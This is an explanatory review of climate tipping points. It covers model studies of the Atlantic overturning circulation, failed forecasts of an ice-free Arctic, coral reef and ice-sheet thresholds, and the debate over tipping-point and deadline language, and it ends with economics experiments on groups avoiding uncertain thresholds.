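
The collapse at 2 °C occurred in a model that the team had deliberately started close to its tipping point. Without that adjustment, the model's AMOC collapses only when about 0.5 sverdrups of extra fresh water are added (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second), roughly 65 times what Greenland's melting now supplies. The team thinks known errors in how the model handles salt and fresh water make it too stable, so they added 0.45 sverdrups throughout as a correction. The AMOC then collapsed under an intermediate emissions scenario, but it recovered under the same scenario when they added only 0.18 sverdrups.

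Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, used a different model, which also simulates the melting of Greenland. The AMOC weakened almost linearly with warming, from 17 sverdrups before industrialization to about 6 at 7 °C. Tripling the rate of emissions made little difference to its strength at a given temperature. When they reversed the warming, the current recovered, even from states that other researchers would call collapsed. They reversed it by removing as much carbon dioxide each year as the world now emits, which is far beyond any realistic plan. The current also recovered from 2 and 4 °C of warming at half that rate, though recovery from the highest temperatures took centuries.

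Guo and colleagues used a model related to one whose circulation recovers quickly from doses of fresh water that permanently shut down the circulation in some other models. They did not move their model closer to tipping. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how close the real AMOC already is to tipping, which neither experiment measures. In both teams' models, the AMOC fared better with less warming, which matters for policy. It recovered under a low-emissions scenario in van Westen and colleagues' model, and it weakened less when the world warmed less in Guo and colleagues' model.

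The usual estimate of the AMOC's threshold is 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C and low confidence. It comes from a review of the whole field, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022). The low end of the range is about today's warming, and the high end is more than the world is likely to reach this century even with very high emissions.

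More research may not reduce this range to a single number. In *Stochastic Bifurcation of the North Atlantic Circulation*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) ran one NASA model ten times under the same mid-range emissions scenario, changing only the starting conditions. The AMOC stayed strong in eight runs but, because of chance variations in sea ice, nearly shut down in the far north in the other two and remained that way for about 800 years. Kopp and colleagues argue that a threshold in the ordinary sense should give the same result every time for the same emissions, so models like this one have no critical temperature to discover. The AMOC could still have two stable states, but the useful quantity would then be the probability of collapse on a given emissions path, which no one has reliably estimated.

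### Arctic summer sea ice

Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the research literature. Bright ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so melting leads to more melting. Lindsay and Zhang (2005), in *The Thinning of Arctic Sea Ice, 1988–2003*, suggested that this feedback had begun driving a new era of thinning around 1990. In September 2007 the ice shrank to a little over 4 million square kilometres, far below any earlier year in the satellite record, and some scientists began to predict when it would disappear.

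The BBC reported that Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School told a conference in December 2007 that Arctic summers could be ice-free by 2013, and that he thought even this might be too conservative. At the Copenhagen climate summit two years later, Al Gore cited a 75 per cent chance of an ice-free summer within five to seven years. Gore credited Maslowski's work, but Maslowski said he did not know where the figure came from. After the ice shrank to a new record low of 3.4 million square kilometres in 2012, Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University predicted in the *Guardian* that it would be gone in the summer of 2015 or 2016.

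Specialists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice remain. About 5 million remained in September 2013 and about 4 million in September 2016. By 2025, no summer had broken the record low set in 2012. The forecasters who had predicted an ice-free Arctic had extended a steep recent fall, caused partly by unusual weather, and treated it as the start of a collapse.

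The idea that Arctic summer sea ice has a tipping point failed for a separate reason. In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011) removed all the ice from a climate model at the beginning of July. Within about two years, the ice returned to the normal amount for that climate. Open water reflects less sunlight than ice, so it absorbs more heat in summer. But it also loses heat quickly in autumn and winter, and thin new ice thickens faster than old ice because it insulates the sea less. These effects outweigh the extra heat absorbed in summer. In the simple equation, the feedback exists, but its gain stays below 1.

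Arctic summer sea ice shrinks roughly in proportion to warming, and it would return if the world cooled. Notz and Stroeve (2016), in *Observed Arctic sea-ice loss directly follows anthropogenic CO₂ emission*, found that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted reduces September ice by about three square metres. Kopp and colleagues note that most specialists no longer regard summer sea ice as a tipping point, though reviews of tipping points often still list it.

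The loss of Arctic sea ice is still an important and near-term problem. The IPCC expects at least one practically ice-free September before 2050 in every scenario it considered. The forecasters correctly predicted that the ice would decline but overestimated how fast, and anyone who dismissed the whole problem in 2016 because the deadline had passed would also have been wrong.

### Coral reefs

In *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025) made the strongest claim so far that a tipping point is already being crossed. They wrote that warm-water coral reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point" at 1.4 °C of warming. They put the threshold at 1.2 °C (range 1.0 to 1.5 °C). Three years earlier, Armstrong McKay and colleagues had put it at 1.5 °C (range 1.0 to 2.0 °C).

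When water stays too hot for too long, corals bleach, expelling the algae that feed them. A reef can recover, but this often takes a decade or more, and marine heatwaves now come more often than that. If seaweed covers the dead coral, young corals have difficulty settling, which can keep the reef dominated by seaweed. The bleaching event that began in 2023 exposed more than four fifths of the world's reef area to dangerous heat. In 2018, the IPCC expected 70 to 90 per cent of reef-building corals to disappear at 1.5 °C of warming and more than 99 per cent at 2 °C.

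Reef scientists disagree about whether a single global threshold describes reef decline well. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were declining, but told the *Guardian* there was growing evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could remain viable even at 2 °C. Reefs also differ in their species, currents and past exposure to heat, so a threshold for all of them can only be a kind of average. Lenton and colleagues recommend reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution to make reefs more resilient. If this works, the temperature at which a reef tips depends partly on local fishing and pollution.

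Warming of 1.4 °C is above the best estimate of the reefs' threshold but within the estimated range. Reefs are suffering mass dieback at today's temperatures, and most will probably not survive much more heat. The claim that reefs as a group have a threshold at 1.2 °C, and that the world has passed it, rests on expert judgement about how fast corals can adapt. Mumby disagrees with that judgement, but he and the report largely agree about what is happening on the reefs now. Even if the world has passed the threshold, Lenton and colleagues say that bringing warming back below 1.5 °C, towards 1 °C, could still prevent the permanent loss of reefs.

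### Ice that goes slowly and does not come back

The scientific case for irreversibility is much stronger for ice sheets, but "imminent" is a much less accurate description of their loss. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, so it melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that deepens inland, so retreat exposes ever thicker ice to the ocean. Kopp and colleagues describe ice-sheet loss as irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on human timescales.

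Guo and colleagues simulated the Greenland ice sheet and the AMOC in the same model, under the same warming and cooling, so the two can be compared directly. The AMOC recovered as the world cooled, but Greenland kept losing ice while temperatures held steady, and cooling only slowed the loss. By the time the temperature returned to its pre-industrial level, the melting had raised sea level by about 0.2 metres after a peak of 1.5 °C and about 3.5 metres after a peak of 6 °C. In the 6 °C case, Greenland had lost nearly half its ice. The amount of ice left depended largely on the highest temperature reached rather than the final one.

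These figures may be somewhat high, since the model simulated a loss of about 4,100 billion tonnes of ice between 2002 and 2014, while satellites recorded about 3,000 billion. The simulation took about three centuries of steady warming to reach 6 °C. Greenland had by then added about 1.5 metres to sea level, so most of the rise came later, when changing the temperature could not stop it quickly.

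The 2025 report is inconsistent about the current state of the ice sheets. Its summary says they are approaching their tipping points, while its key messages say that parts of them may already have crossed. Both statements fit the evidence, because estimates of the thresholds begin below today's warming. Crossing a threshold would not by itself make several metres of sea-level rise certain, because an ice sheet can survive a long overshoot. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on Greenland in which later cooling substantially limited the ice loss.

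### What happens at 1.5 °C

Armstrong McKay and colleagues gave their review a title that many people have shortened to "tipping points at 1.5 °C". They combined evidence from past climates, observations and models, and used their judgement to settle on a best estimate and a range for each element. These are some of the results:

| Tipping element | Best estimate of threshold (°C) | Range (°C) | Time for most of the change |
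|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3.0 | 1,000–15,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 500–13,000 years |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | about 10 years |
| Abrupt thaw of permafrost | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 100–300 years |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8 | 1.1–3.8 | 5–50 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 | 2.0–6.0 | 50–200 years |
| AMOC | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 15–300 years |

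"Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming *could* trigger *multiple* climate tipping points" is an accurate title. In the paper, Armstrong McKay and colleagues called a tipping point possible once warming passed the bottom of its estimated temperature range, and likely once warming passed the best estimate. Four of the best estimates are 1.5 °C, and two more are between 1.5 °C and 2 °C.

On the table's ranges, the danger begins below 1 °C for Greenland and keeps growing past 2 °C for almost everything, with no sudden jump at 1.5 °C. The two ice sheets, the reefs and the permafrost are so different that they are unlikely to share a threshold to a tenth of a degree, and their common figure of 1.5 °C probably owes a lot to rounding and judgement. That number stands out because governments chose it as a goal in Paris in 2015, largely because of economic harm and the needs of vulnerable countries, according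 to Kopp and colleagues. If warming reaches 1.6 °C, the case for stopping it there will be about as strong as the case for stopping at 1.5 °C was.

The title also gives no timescale. Of the four elements with best estimates at 1.5 °C, only the reefs would change within a decade or so. Crossing the threshold for the ice sheets would start a loss of ice that takes at least five centuries and perhaps more than ten thousand years, and the estimates assume that the warming lasts. The paper does not list Arctic summer sea ice as a tipping element because the team found no threshold for it.

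The same ranges partly support the 2025 report's warnings. Lenton and colleagues say that the AMOC is at risk of collapse below 2 °C. The estimated range for its threshold starts at 1.4 °C, which is consistent with that warning, but the best estimate is 4 °C. They say the Amazon is also at risk below 2 °C, but only from warming and deforestation together.

### Where caution may understate the danger

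The milder estimates may understate the risk. The IPCC judges an AMOC collapse very unlikely this century, but it relies on climate models, and several lines of evidence suggest that these models make the current too stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) compares the loss of stability in ocean observations with the loss in models. The models matched present-day observations only after their simulated warming had passed the Paris goal. If that comparison is right, the real AMOC could tip much earlier than the models suggest.

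Models have underestimated the speed of change before. Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) found in *Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast* that the ice had shrunk faster than in nearly all the models of the time. The standard projections put ice loss too late in the same years that Maslowski was predicting an ice-free summer far too early.

Most models leave out Greenland's meltwater, but the 2026 studies of its effects, including one by Guo and colleagues, found that it adds only a little to the weakening that warming causes anyway. The omission is therefore less worrying than it once seemed.

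Projections that stop at 2100 also leave out later collapses. An ocean current could pass its point of no return in 2090 and fail in 2150, and nearly all of the harm from ice sheets would come after 2100. Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, argued that because nobody can estimate the tipping times, people need to be more careful than if they had a reliable date. Each tenth of a degree of warming raises the probability of tipping, which is a reason to cut emissions even without a date, but it doesn't give campaigners a deadline.

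## How tipping and deadline language spread, and the dispute over it

British newspapers mentioned climate tipping points in 2002, three years before the first research paper on them. Russill and Nyssa found this by searching newspapers and journals for the phrase. A standard index of scientific papers listed 929 articles on "global climate change" from 1993 to 2003 and another 607 from 2003 to 2007, and none mentioned tipping points. A wider search found three main research papers on tipping points from before 2007. All three were about Arctic sea ice, and one used the phrase only in its title.

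Russill and Nyssa searched five American and three British newspapers for articles published from 1988 to 2007 that mentioned a climate tipping point. They found 108 in the American papers and 222 in the British ones, and the phrase caught on only after Hansen's lecture of December 2005. Fewer than 15 per cent of the articles used it more than once, and few explained it. When reporters did define it, they often did so in frightening terms, as in a 2007 *New York Times* article about damage that would push the Amazon into "an irreversible cycle of self-destruction". More often they mentioned a tipping point and described what might lie beyond it without indicating how likely that was, so a reader could learn that a danger was large but not whether it was near.

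Scientists and press offices also spread the phrase "tipping point". A 2007 paper by Hansen and colleagues used it three times and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify saying Arctic sea ice had passed one, but NASA's press release about the paper emphasised "critical tipping points". Other scientists relabelled existing results. A 2007 review of coral reefs cited work by Peter Mumby in support of a tipping point, although Mumby's paper had referred only to thresholds. Mumby co-wrote the review, so this was a change of vocabulary rather than a misreading. The IPCC did not use the term in its 2007 assessment, but *USA Today* covered the assessment under a headline about whether Earth was near its "tipping points".

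In *Tipping Points and Climate Change*, van der Hel, Hellsten and Steen (2018) traced the phrase "tipping point" up to 2014 in 326 articles from major newspapers around the world and 301 scientific articles. The newspaper articles all had both "climate" and "tipping point" in the headline or opening paragraph. The researchers examined who used the phrase, whose authority they cited and whether they put it in quotation marks.

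They trace the use of "tipping point" for the climate system to an interview that Schellnhuber gave the BBC in 2004. He had tried out "switch-and-choke points" and "large scale discontinuities", but the reporter picked up "tipping point". Most of the newspaper articles in their sample from 2005 were still about tipping points that people wanted or expected in public opinion and policy. That summer, reporters began to write about tipping points in the climate itself, often in quotation marks to show that the term came from scientists. The number of newspaper articles peaked at 61 in 2007 and fell to 33 in 2009, while the number of scientific articles rose from 7 a year to 30.

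Van der Hel and colleagues found that scientists first used "tipping point" to warn people and then built a theory around it, whereas scientific metaphors usually begin as technical terms and reach the public later. From about 2011 politicians used the term too, and it often meant little more than a big change. In 2014 John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, warned of "a tipping point of no return".

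Both studies support the critics' complaint that scientists chose the phrase for its effect on the public. That doesn't discredit the science, because the mathematics of folds is much older than the phrase. Russill and Nyssa also warn that publication dates are a poor guide to influence, since scientists discuss ideas informally long before they publish. Neither study examined what readers understood by the phrase.

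### Tipping points everywhere

These texts usually describe climate tipping points as dangerous and beyond human control, but present social tipping points mostly as something to hope for. Discussion of social tipping points grew as researchers looked for ways to cut emissions quickly.

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues reviewed how different disciplines define "tipping point" in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (2018). They counted 23 distinct features in the definitions and found no clear pattern of each discipline using its own set. Milkoreit's 2023 review, *Social tipping points everywhere?*, warned that researchers were overusing the label for social change. For example, calling the spread of electric cars a tipping point implies that sales will keep rising by themselves after some level, which a researcher would have to demonstrate.

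The label also hides disagreement about what is desirable. Kopp and colleagues quote a December 2023 letter in which Haitham Al Ghais, the head of the oil exporters' group OPEC, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". He saw this as a threat, but many activists at that month's climate summit would have welcomed such a tipping point.

Milkoreit also used interviews and a survey of people at the 2017 UN talks to study what climate negotiators understood by the term. She found that 61 per cent of negotiators and 53 per cent of participants from non-governmental organisations were unfamiliar with climate tipping points. Participants often confused them with the temperature limits that governments had negotiated. The confusion is understandable, since negotiators debate limits of 1.5 and 2 °C and also hear scientists talk about critical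 temperatures.

The survey is nine years old, and awareness may have improved since. But Milkoreit, Boettcher and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge co-production and science-policy engagement*, still thought that misconceptions and lack of awareness were limiting officials' use of the science. Other people made the same mistake as the negotiators. Kopp and colleagues found many references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point" in news articles and even in scientific papers.

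### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The IPCC expected the world to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. Keeping warming at or near that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

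The report also estimated that people could release another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so these amounts would last roughly 10 and 14 years, or longer if people cut emissions early.

The year 2030 was therefore a milestone towards a political target. The IPCC identified no physical threshold in that year. If countries missed the milestone, they would have to cut emissions faster afterwards, remove more carbon dioxide from the air, or accept more than 1.5 °C of warming.

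The *Guardian* reported the IPCC's findings under a headline about having 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. At Davos in January 2019, the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg said that, according to the IPCC, the world had less than 12 years before it could no longer undo its mistakes. The same month, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later said nobody should have taken this literally. In April 2019, Thunberg told British members of parliament that unless people made unprecedented changes, they would set off an irreversible chain reaction beyond human control around 2030.

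These speakers had changed what would happen at the end of the 12 years. The report gave 12 years as the time available to cut emissions almost by half. Thunberg described it as the time left before damage became irreversible, and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of it as the time left before the disaster itself. Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist who helped write the report, published an article that April asking protesters to be wary of the slogan. He pointed out that climate change was already doing harm, that every half degree mattered, and that 1.5 °C did not mark any special danger.

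The slogan was partly right. Total emissions largely determine how warm the world gets, so any temperature limit implies a rough date by which emissions must fall. Without big cuts by that date, it could become impossible to limit warming to 1.5 °C without first overshooting it. But the slogan wrongly equated missing that target with losing the planet.

Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues, including the geographer Mike Hulme, argued against deadlines in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They thought a fixed date would make climate policy seem to succeed or fail on a single day. People might become cynical about the warnings if the date passed and life went on. Those who believed the warnings might decide it was too late to act, or panic into drastic measures. Asayama and colleagues also thought the IPCC had a duty to challenge the deadline slogan openly, because speakers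 were using the panel's authority to support it.

Critics of the 12-year slogan were making a prediction that nobody could check in 2019. Their argument also has to allow for the fact that deadlines are often useful. Governments set dates for closing coal plants or ending petrol car sales because a distant goal is easy to postpone without intermediate dates. Such a date makes clear who has to do what, and missing it by a year doesn't make the effort pointless. The 12-year slogan didn't assign responsibilities, and it implied that effort after the deadline would be pointless.

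The year 2030 will soon be a better test, because people who remember the slogan will see the date arrive without the event they expected. Fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, so a 45 per cent cut by 2030 is practically out of reach.

### The case against "tipping points"

Kopp and colleagues made the most thorough case against tipping-point language in January 2025. The group of ten includes climate scientists, social scientists and Chris Russill, one of the two researchers who first documented the phrase's spread. They accept that many of the processes called tipping points are important, and judge the label by whether it helps researchers understand those processes and helps people respond to them.

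Kopp and colleagues argue that the term "tipping point" is badly defined. They doubt that one framework can offer much insight into ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste, all of which researchers have described with the term. In their view it is as vague as "sustainability" or "resilience", although the word "point" makes it sound precise. Even in climate science, they say, a proposed tipping point may be abrupt or self-sustaining but not both, and a few are neither. The evidence for this part of the critique is strong, and includes Milkoreit's 23 features and the disagreement over Arctic sea ice. However, loose use elsewhere is not a reason for ice-sheet specialists to give up a term they define carefully.

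Kopp and colleagues also argue that talk of tipping points creates urgency without leading to action. Fear attracts attention, they say, but it can also make people feel that nothing they do will matter. A 2006 editorial in *Nature* raised the same worry about fatalism. Kopp and colleagues draw much of their support from general research on fear, risk and political change, and they acknowledge that direct studies are scarce. In the one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That result casts as much doubt on the idea that tipping points make people despair as on the hope that they spur people to act. *Missing the (Tipping) Point*, by Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, describes the research on these psychological effects as confounding.

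Kopp and colleagues also think tipping points are of little use for setting targets. If scientists knew for certain that several parts of the climate would tip at exactly 1.50 °C, they argue, governments would have good reason to make an enormous effort to stop warming at 1.49 °C, perhaps even by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. But the real thresholds are too uncertain to justify treating any one temperature this way.

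Kopp and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a policy based on tipping points should be able to say what a government would do if, and only if, it knew that one was about to be crossed. Coastal planners in some places already allow for the rapid collapse of ice sheets when they estimate future sea levels, without needing a special policy on tipping points. For most other tipping points, according to Kopp and colleagues, researchers have not yet worked out how people could adapt in advance. The only responses available are cutting emissions faster, which is worth doing anyway, and large-scale engineering of the climate or the ice.

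This argument rests largely on logic, and the wide ranges for the thresholds support it. Tipping points therefore cannot be used to set a target to within a tenth of a degree, but they can still help with cruder choices. If the risk of losing an ice sheet rises steeply between 1.5 and 3 °C, that is a reason to prefer a plan leading to 2 °C over one leading to 3 °C, even if nobody knows where the threshold lies. Kopp and colleagues themselves say that concern about such changes has arguably contributed to the adoption of temperature targets.

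The last claim is that if people believe scientists have called 1.5 °C a tipping point, and the world passes it without any obvious change, they may stop believing other warnings. Robert Kopp told Grist that this could damage scientists' credibility at a time when climate change posed many real dangers. He also doubted that anyone could ever name the day on which the West Antarctic ice sheet was collapsing.

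Good evidence shows that people confuse 1.5 °C with a tipping point. The loss of trust is still a prediction, based on research into false alarms about tornadoes and other weather, where people can check a warning within hours. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, but the Paris goal refers to a long-term average, so the world has not yet formally missed it.

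Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims are untested. They list as "testable hypotheses" that talk of tipping points promotes fear and doomism, and that an uneventful passing of 1.5 °C may reduce scientists' credibility. They still think the evidence of confusion is strong enough to justify new wording now. They want researchers to specify whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and to call poorly understood dangers "potential surprises". For social change they suggest "leverage points", which puts the emphasis on what people can do.

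They do not tell everyone to drop the old term, and they expect it to remain in use. The news coverage was blunter, and Scientific American ran the headline *Why ‘Tipping Points’ Are the Wrong Way to Talk about Climate Change*, although the article itself says the concept can still be useful if scientists communicate more clearly.

### Lenton's reply

Timothy Lenton told Grist in an email that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term, and that readers could get the false impression that tipping points don't exist. He said that, in his experience, the framing helps people understand the risks. He also said it made him sad that members of the climate community would rather argue with one another than work together "against a well-organized opposition".

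The reply is right that a hurried reader, particularly one who saw only the headlines, might come away doubting the physics. But Kopp and colleagues do not deny that ice sheets can pass a point of no return, and a shared opponent is no reason to keep a confusing term. On whether the framing works, Lenton offered his own experience, which is weaker evidence than even the few studies his critics cite.

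Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton and Milkoreit, published a fuller defence in 2026. They concede that people often use the term imprecisely and too broadly, which can produce misleading narratives. They recommend a stricter definition and asking what values lie behind each proposed tipping point, since groups differ over which changes are good. Asking this would deal with cases like the OPEC letter.

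They reply to the objection about uncertain thresholds that people make most decisions with imprecise information. They also argue that a threshold that moves as conditions change makes surprises more likely, which strengthens the case for acting early. Kopp and colleagues give much the same practical advice for a different reason, that every fraction of a degree matters. Neither side thinks governments should wait for better estimates.

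They disagree more sharply about whether one theory should cover both climate and society. Abrams and colleagues think shared features such as self-amplifying feedback make it possible to compare lakes, ice sheets and car markets. Kopp and colleagues see no further value in linking changes in the Earth system to changes in society in this way. They point out that there is no reason to assume a sudden physical danger calls for a sudden social change. Steadily replacing boilers and power stations might do more good than searching for the one intervention that tips the market.

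Abrams and colleagues add that "point" can suggest a moment in time, which they consider an effective way to communicate how human pressure leads to tipping, though they do not test this. The same suggestion worries the critics, because listeners may reasonably ask when the tipping will happen.

### Objections to emergency politics

Mike Hulme had been criticising this kind of language well before the declarations. In November 2006, when he was director of Britain's Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, he wrote for the BBC that a discourse of catastrophe was distorting what scientists knew. Hansen, by contrast, thought "scientific reticence" was making the IPCC's reports too mild, and Russill and Nyssa recount that this was how he explained the gap between its warnings and his own.

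Hulme's later objections are more political. In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019) he argued that declaring an emergency puts one goal, usually net zero emissions by a certain date, above everything else that governments owe their citizens. That goal can conflict with the others, as when biofuel plantations reduce reported emissions but take land from people who need it for food. A council that judges every policy by its effect on carbon emissions could miss such harm.

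Others worry about how emergencies change decision-making. Lucy Holmes McHugh, Maria Carmen Lemos and Tiffany Morrison reviewed what emergency framing might mean for government in *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* (2021). An emergency favours speed, so fewer people may make the decisions and others may have less time to object. This is most likely to hurt people who already have little influence, such as residents near a proposed dam or mine for battery metals.

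Geoengineering is the example that critics raise most often. Reflecting sunlight could lower temperatures within a year or two, far faster than cutting emissions can. If the public accepts that only a few years remain, a technology that works quickly becomes harder to refuse, even though it might alter rainfall and would have to continue for as long as the extra carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Kopp and colleagues share this concern. But the uncertainty of the thresholds is a weaker argument against geoengineering than they suggest, because someone who fears an unknown threshold could want it as insurance at any temperature. Their argument is strongest against using geoengineering to hold warming just below 1.5 °C.

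These objections are about what could happen. James Patterson and colleagues reviewed the social science in *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (2021) and concluded that the effects of emergency framing can vary along five dimensions. For instance, declaring an emergency can bring people into politics or shut them out, depending on who declares it and what they do next. A town council that declares a climate emergency is therefore not necessarily on the way to authoritarian rule.

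Defenders of emergency language answer that ordinary politics has had time to act and has failed. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and by 2018 annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than half. Defenders argue that the usual bargaining between interests is itself the danger, because it gives those who profit from delay repeated opportunities to cause it. The climate scientist James Risbey made a related point in 2008 when he distinguished alarmist descriptions of climate change from alarming ones. A description can be frightening because it is accurate, and softening it would then mislead people.

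Some campaigners have also tried to meet the objection about democracy. Extinction Rebellion in Britain demanded a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot would decide how the country should respond. This would mean more deliberation, but the movement limited it in advance by also demanding net zero emissions by 2025. Britain was still far from that goal when the year ended.

The slow progress since 1992 is a strong reason to try something different, but it does not show that calling the problem an emergency will speed anything up. The American psychologist Margaret Klein Salamon argued in 2016 that people and institutions can enter an "emergency mode" in which they put nearly all their effort into one task. Her main example was the United States in the Second World War, when factories switched from making cars to tanks and aircraft within months. Full mobilisation followed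 the attack on Pearl Harbor, whereas climate campaigners are trying to produce the same response with words, before any single event has made the danger obvious to everyone.

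## Laboratory games about avoiding a threshold

People who cite tipping points in climate talks hope that a shared danger will make countries act together. Economists have tested this idea on a small scale with games in which a group of students loses real money unless its members contribute enough. The games suggest that people cooperate well to avoid a threshold when they know where it is, and much less well when they know only roughly where it is.

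Cutting emissions is normally a free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so each does better by leaving the work to others, though all would be better off acting together. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that whether a threshold changes this dilemma depends almost entirely on how precisely countries know where the threshold is.

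### Why the location matters

Suppose ten players each lose 15 if the group contributes less than a threshold of 60 units, which everyone knows, and each unit costs 1. If the other nine players give 54 between them, the tenth can pay 6 to avoid losing 15. Giving one unit less would save 1 but lose 15. A player who expects the others to do their share therefore has a selfish reason to do the same, which turns the free-rider problem into a coordination problem.

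Coordination can still fail. If nobody else gives anything, one player's 6 units are wasted, so everyone giving nothing is also a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone). The players need a way to settle on the better outcome, and Barrett thinks treaties are very good at providing one. A treaty only has to set each country's share, because fear of the catastrophe is enough to make countries comply.

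If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 110 units, each extra unit given within that range lowers the chance of the loss by 1 percentage point. On average, this saves the giver 0.15 and the whole group 1.5. The unit costs the giver 1, so each player holds back even though the group would gain. If all ten players gave 11 units, they would be safe, and each would have given up 11 instead of losing 15. But any one of them could then do better by giving less.

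If the range is only 10 units wide, from 55 to 65, one more unit within it lowers the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points. That unit is worth 1.5 to its giver, more than it costs, so a player gains by giving if the others have given enough to bring the total into the range. The incentive switches at a width of 15 units, where a unit is worth exactly what it costs.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20, a player who goes by the average still compares a cost of 6 with an expected loss of 15. But a large enough loss can, in theory, make giving worthwhile even when the threshold is poorly known. Players who stood to lose 150 each would find it worth giving even if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 units.

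### The original game

Most later experiments follow the design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

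Each player's fair share was €20. With a 90 per cent risk, players kept €20 if everyone in their group paid this share, but could expect only €4 if nobody contributed. Even so, only five of the ten groups facing that risk reached the target. Groups generally failed at the lower risks, but they also had less reason to contribute. Players who gave nothing could expect to keep €36 with a 10 per cent risk, and with a 50 per cent risk they could expect €20, the same as if everyone had paid the fair share.

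Barrett thought the groups facing the 90 per cent risk had failed mainly because the players could not communicate. The target was known and worth reaching, so the players only needed to agree on it. He and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then designed a game in which players could announce their intentions.

### Moving the threshold

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual warming. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, or between €10 and €20 in the treatments with an uncertain loss.

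Players made nonbinding proposals for the group's total and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions, and then paid. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, it was set after they paid by spinning a computerized wheel, within a range the players knew. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges, with 300 new students. The results of both experiments are as follows:

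| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group total (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 154 |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 117 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 113 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups worse at avoiding the threshold. This was a fairly easy test because a fair share of 15 chips cost only €6, and even the smallest possible loss was €10. It did not test how people behave when they suspect there may be no loss at all. In Milinski's game, players had a 10 per cent chance of escaping unharmed, and half the groups failed.

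Uncertainty about the threshold did far more damage. With a range of 100 to 200, only one group in ten bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping a €15 loss, and its chance was 7 per cent. On average, players proposed a group total of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but bought fewer than 8. Only 18 per cent kept their pledges, compared with 98 per cent when the threshold was known. In a later questionnaire, players facing an uncertain threshold said they had used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

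The 2014 experiment tested Barrett's dividing line. An expensive chip cost €1 but returned €0.05 to its buyer, so the incentive should switch when the range of possible thresholds is 15/0.95, or 15.8, chips wide. The experiment used ranges of 10 and 20 chips, both with an expected threshold of 150. With the range of 10, four groups were certain to avoid the loss and the other six had a chance of between 30 and 80 per cent. With the range of 20, no group reached even the lowest possible threshold.

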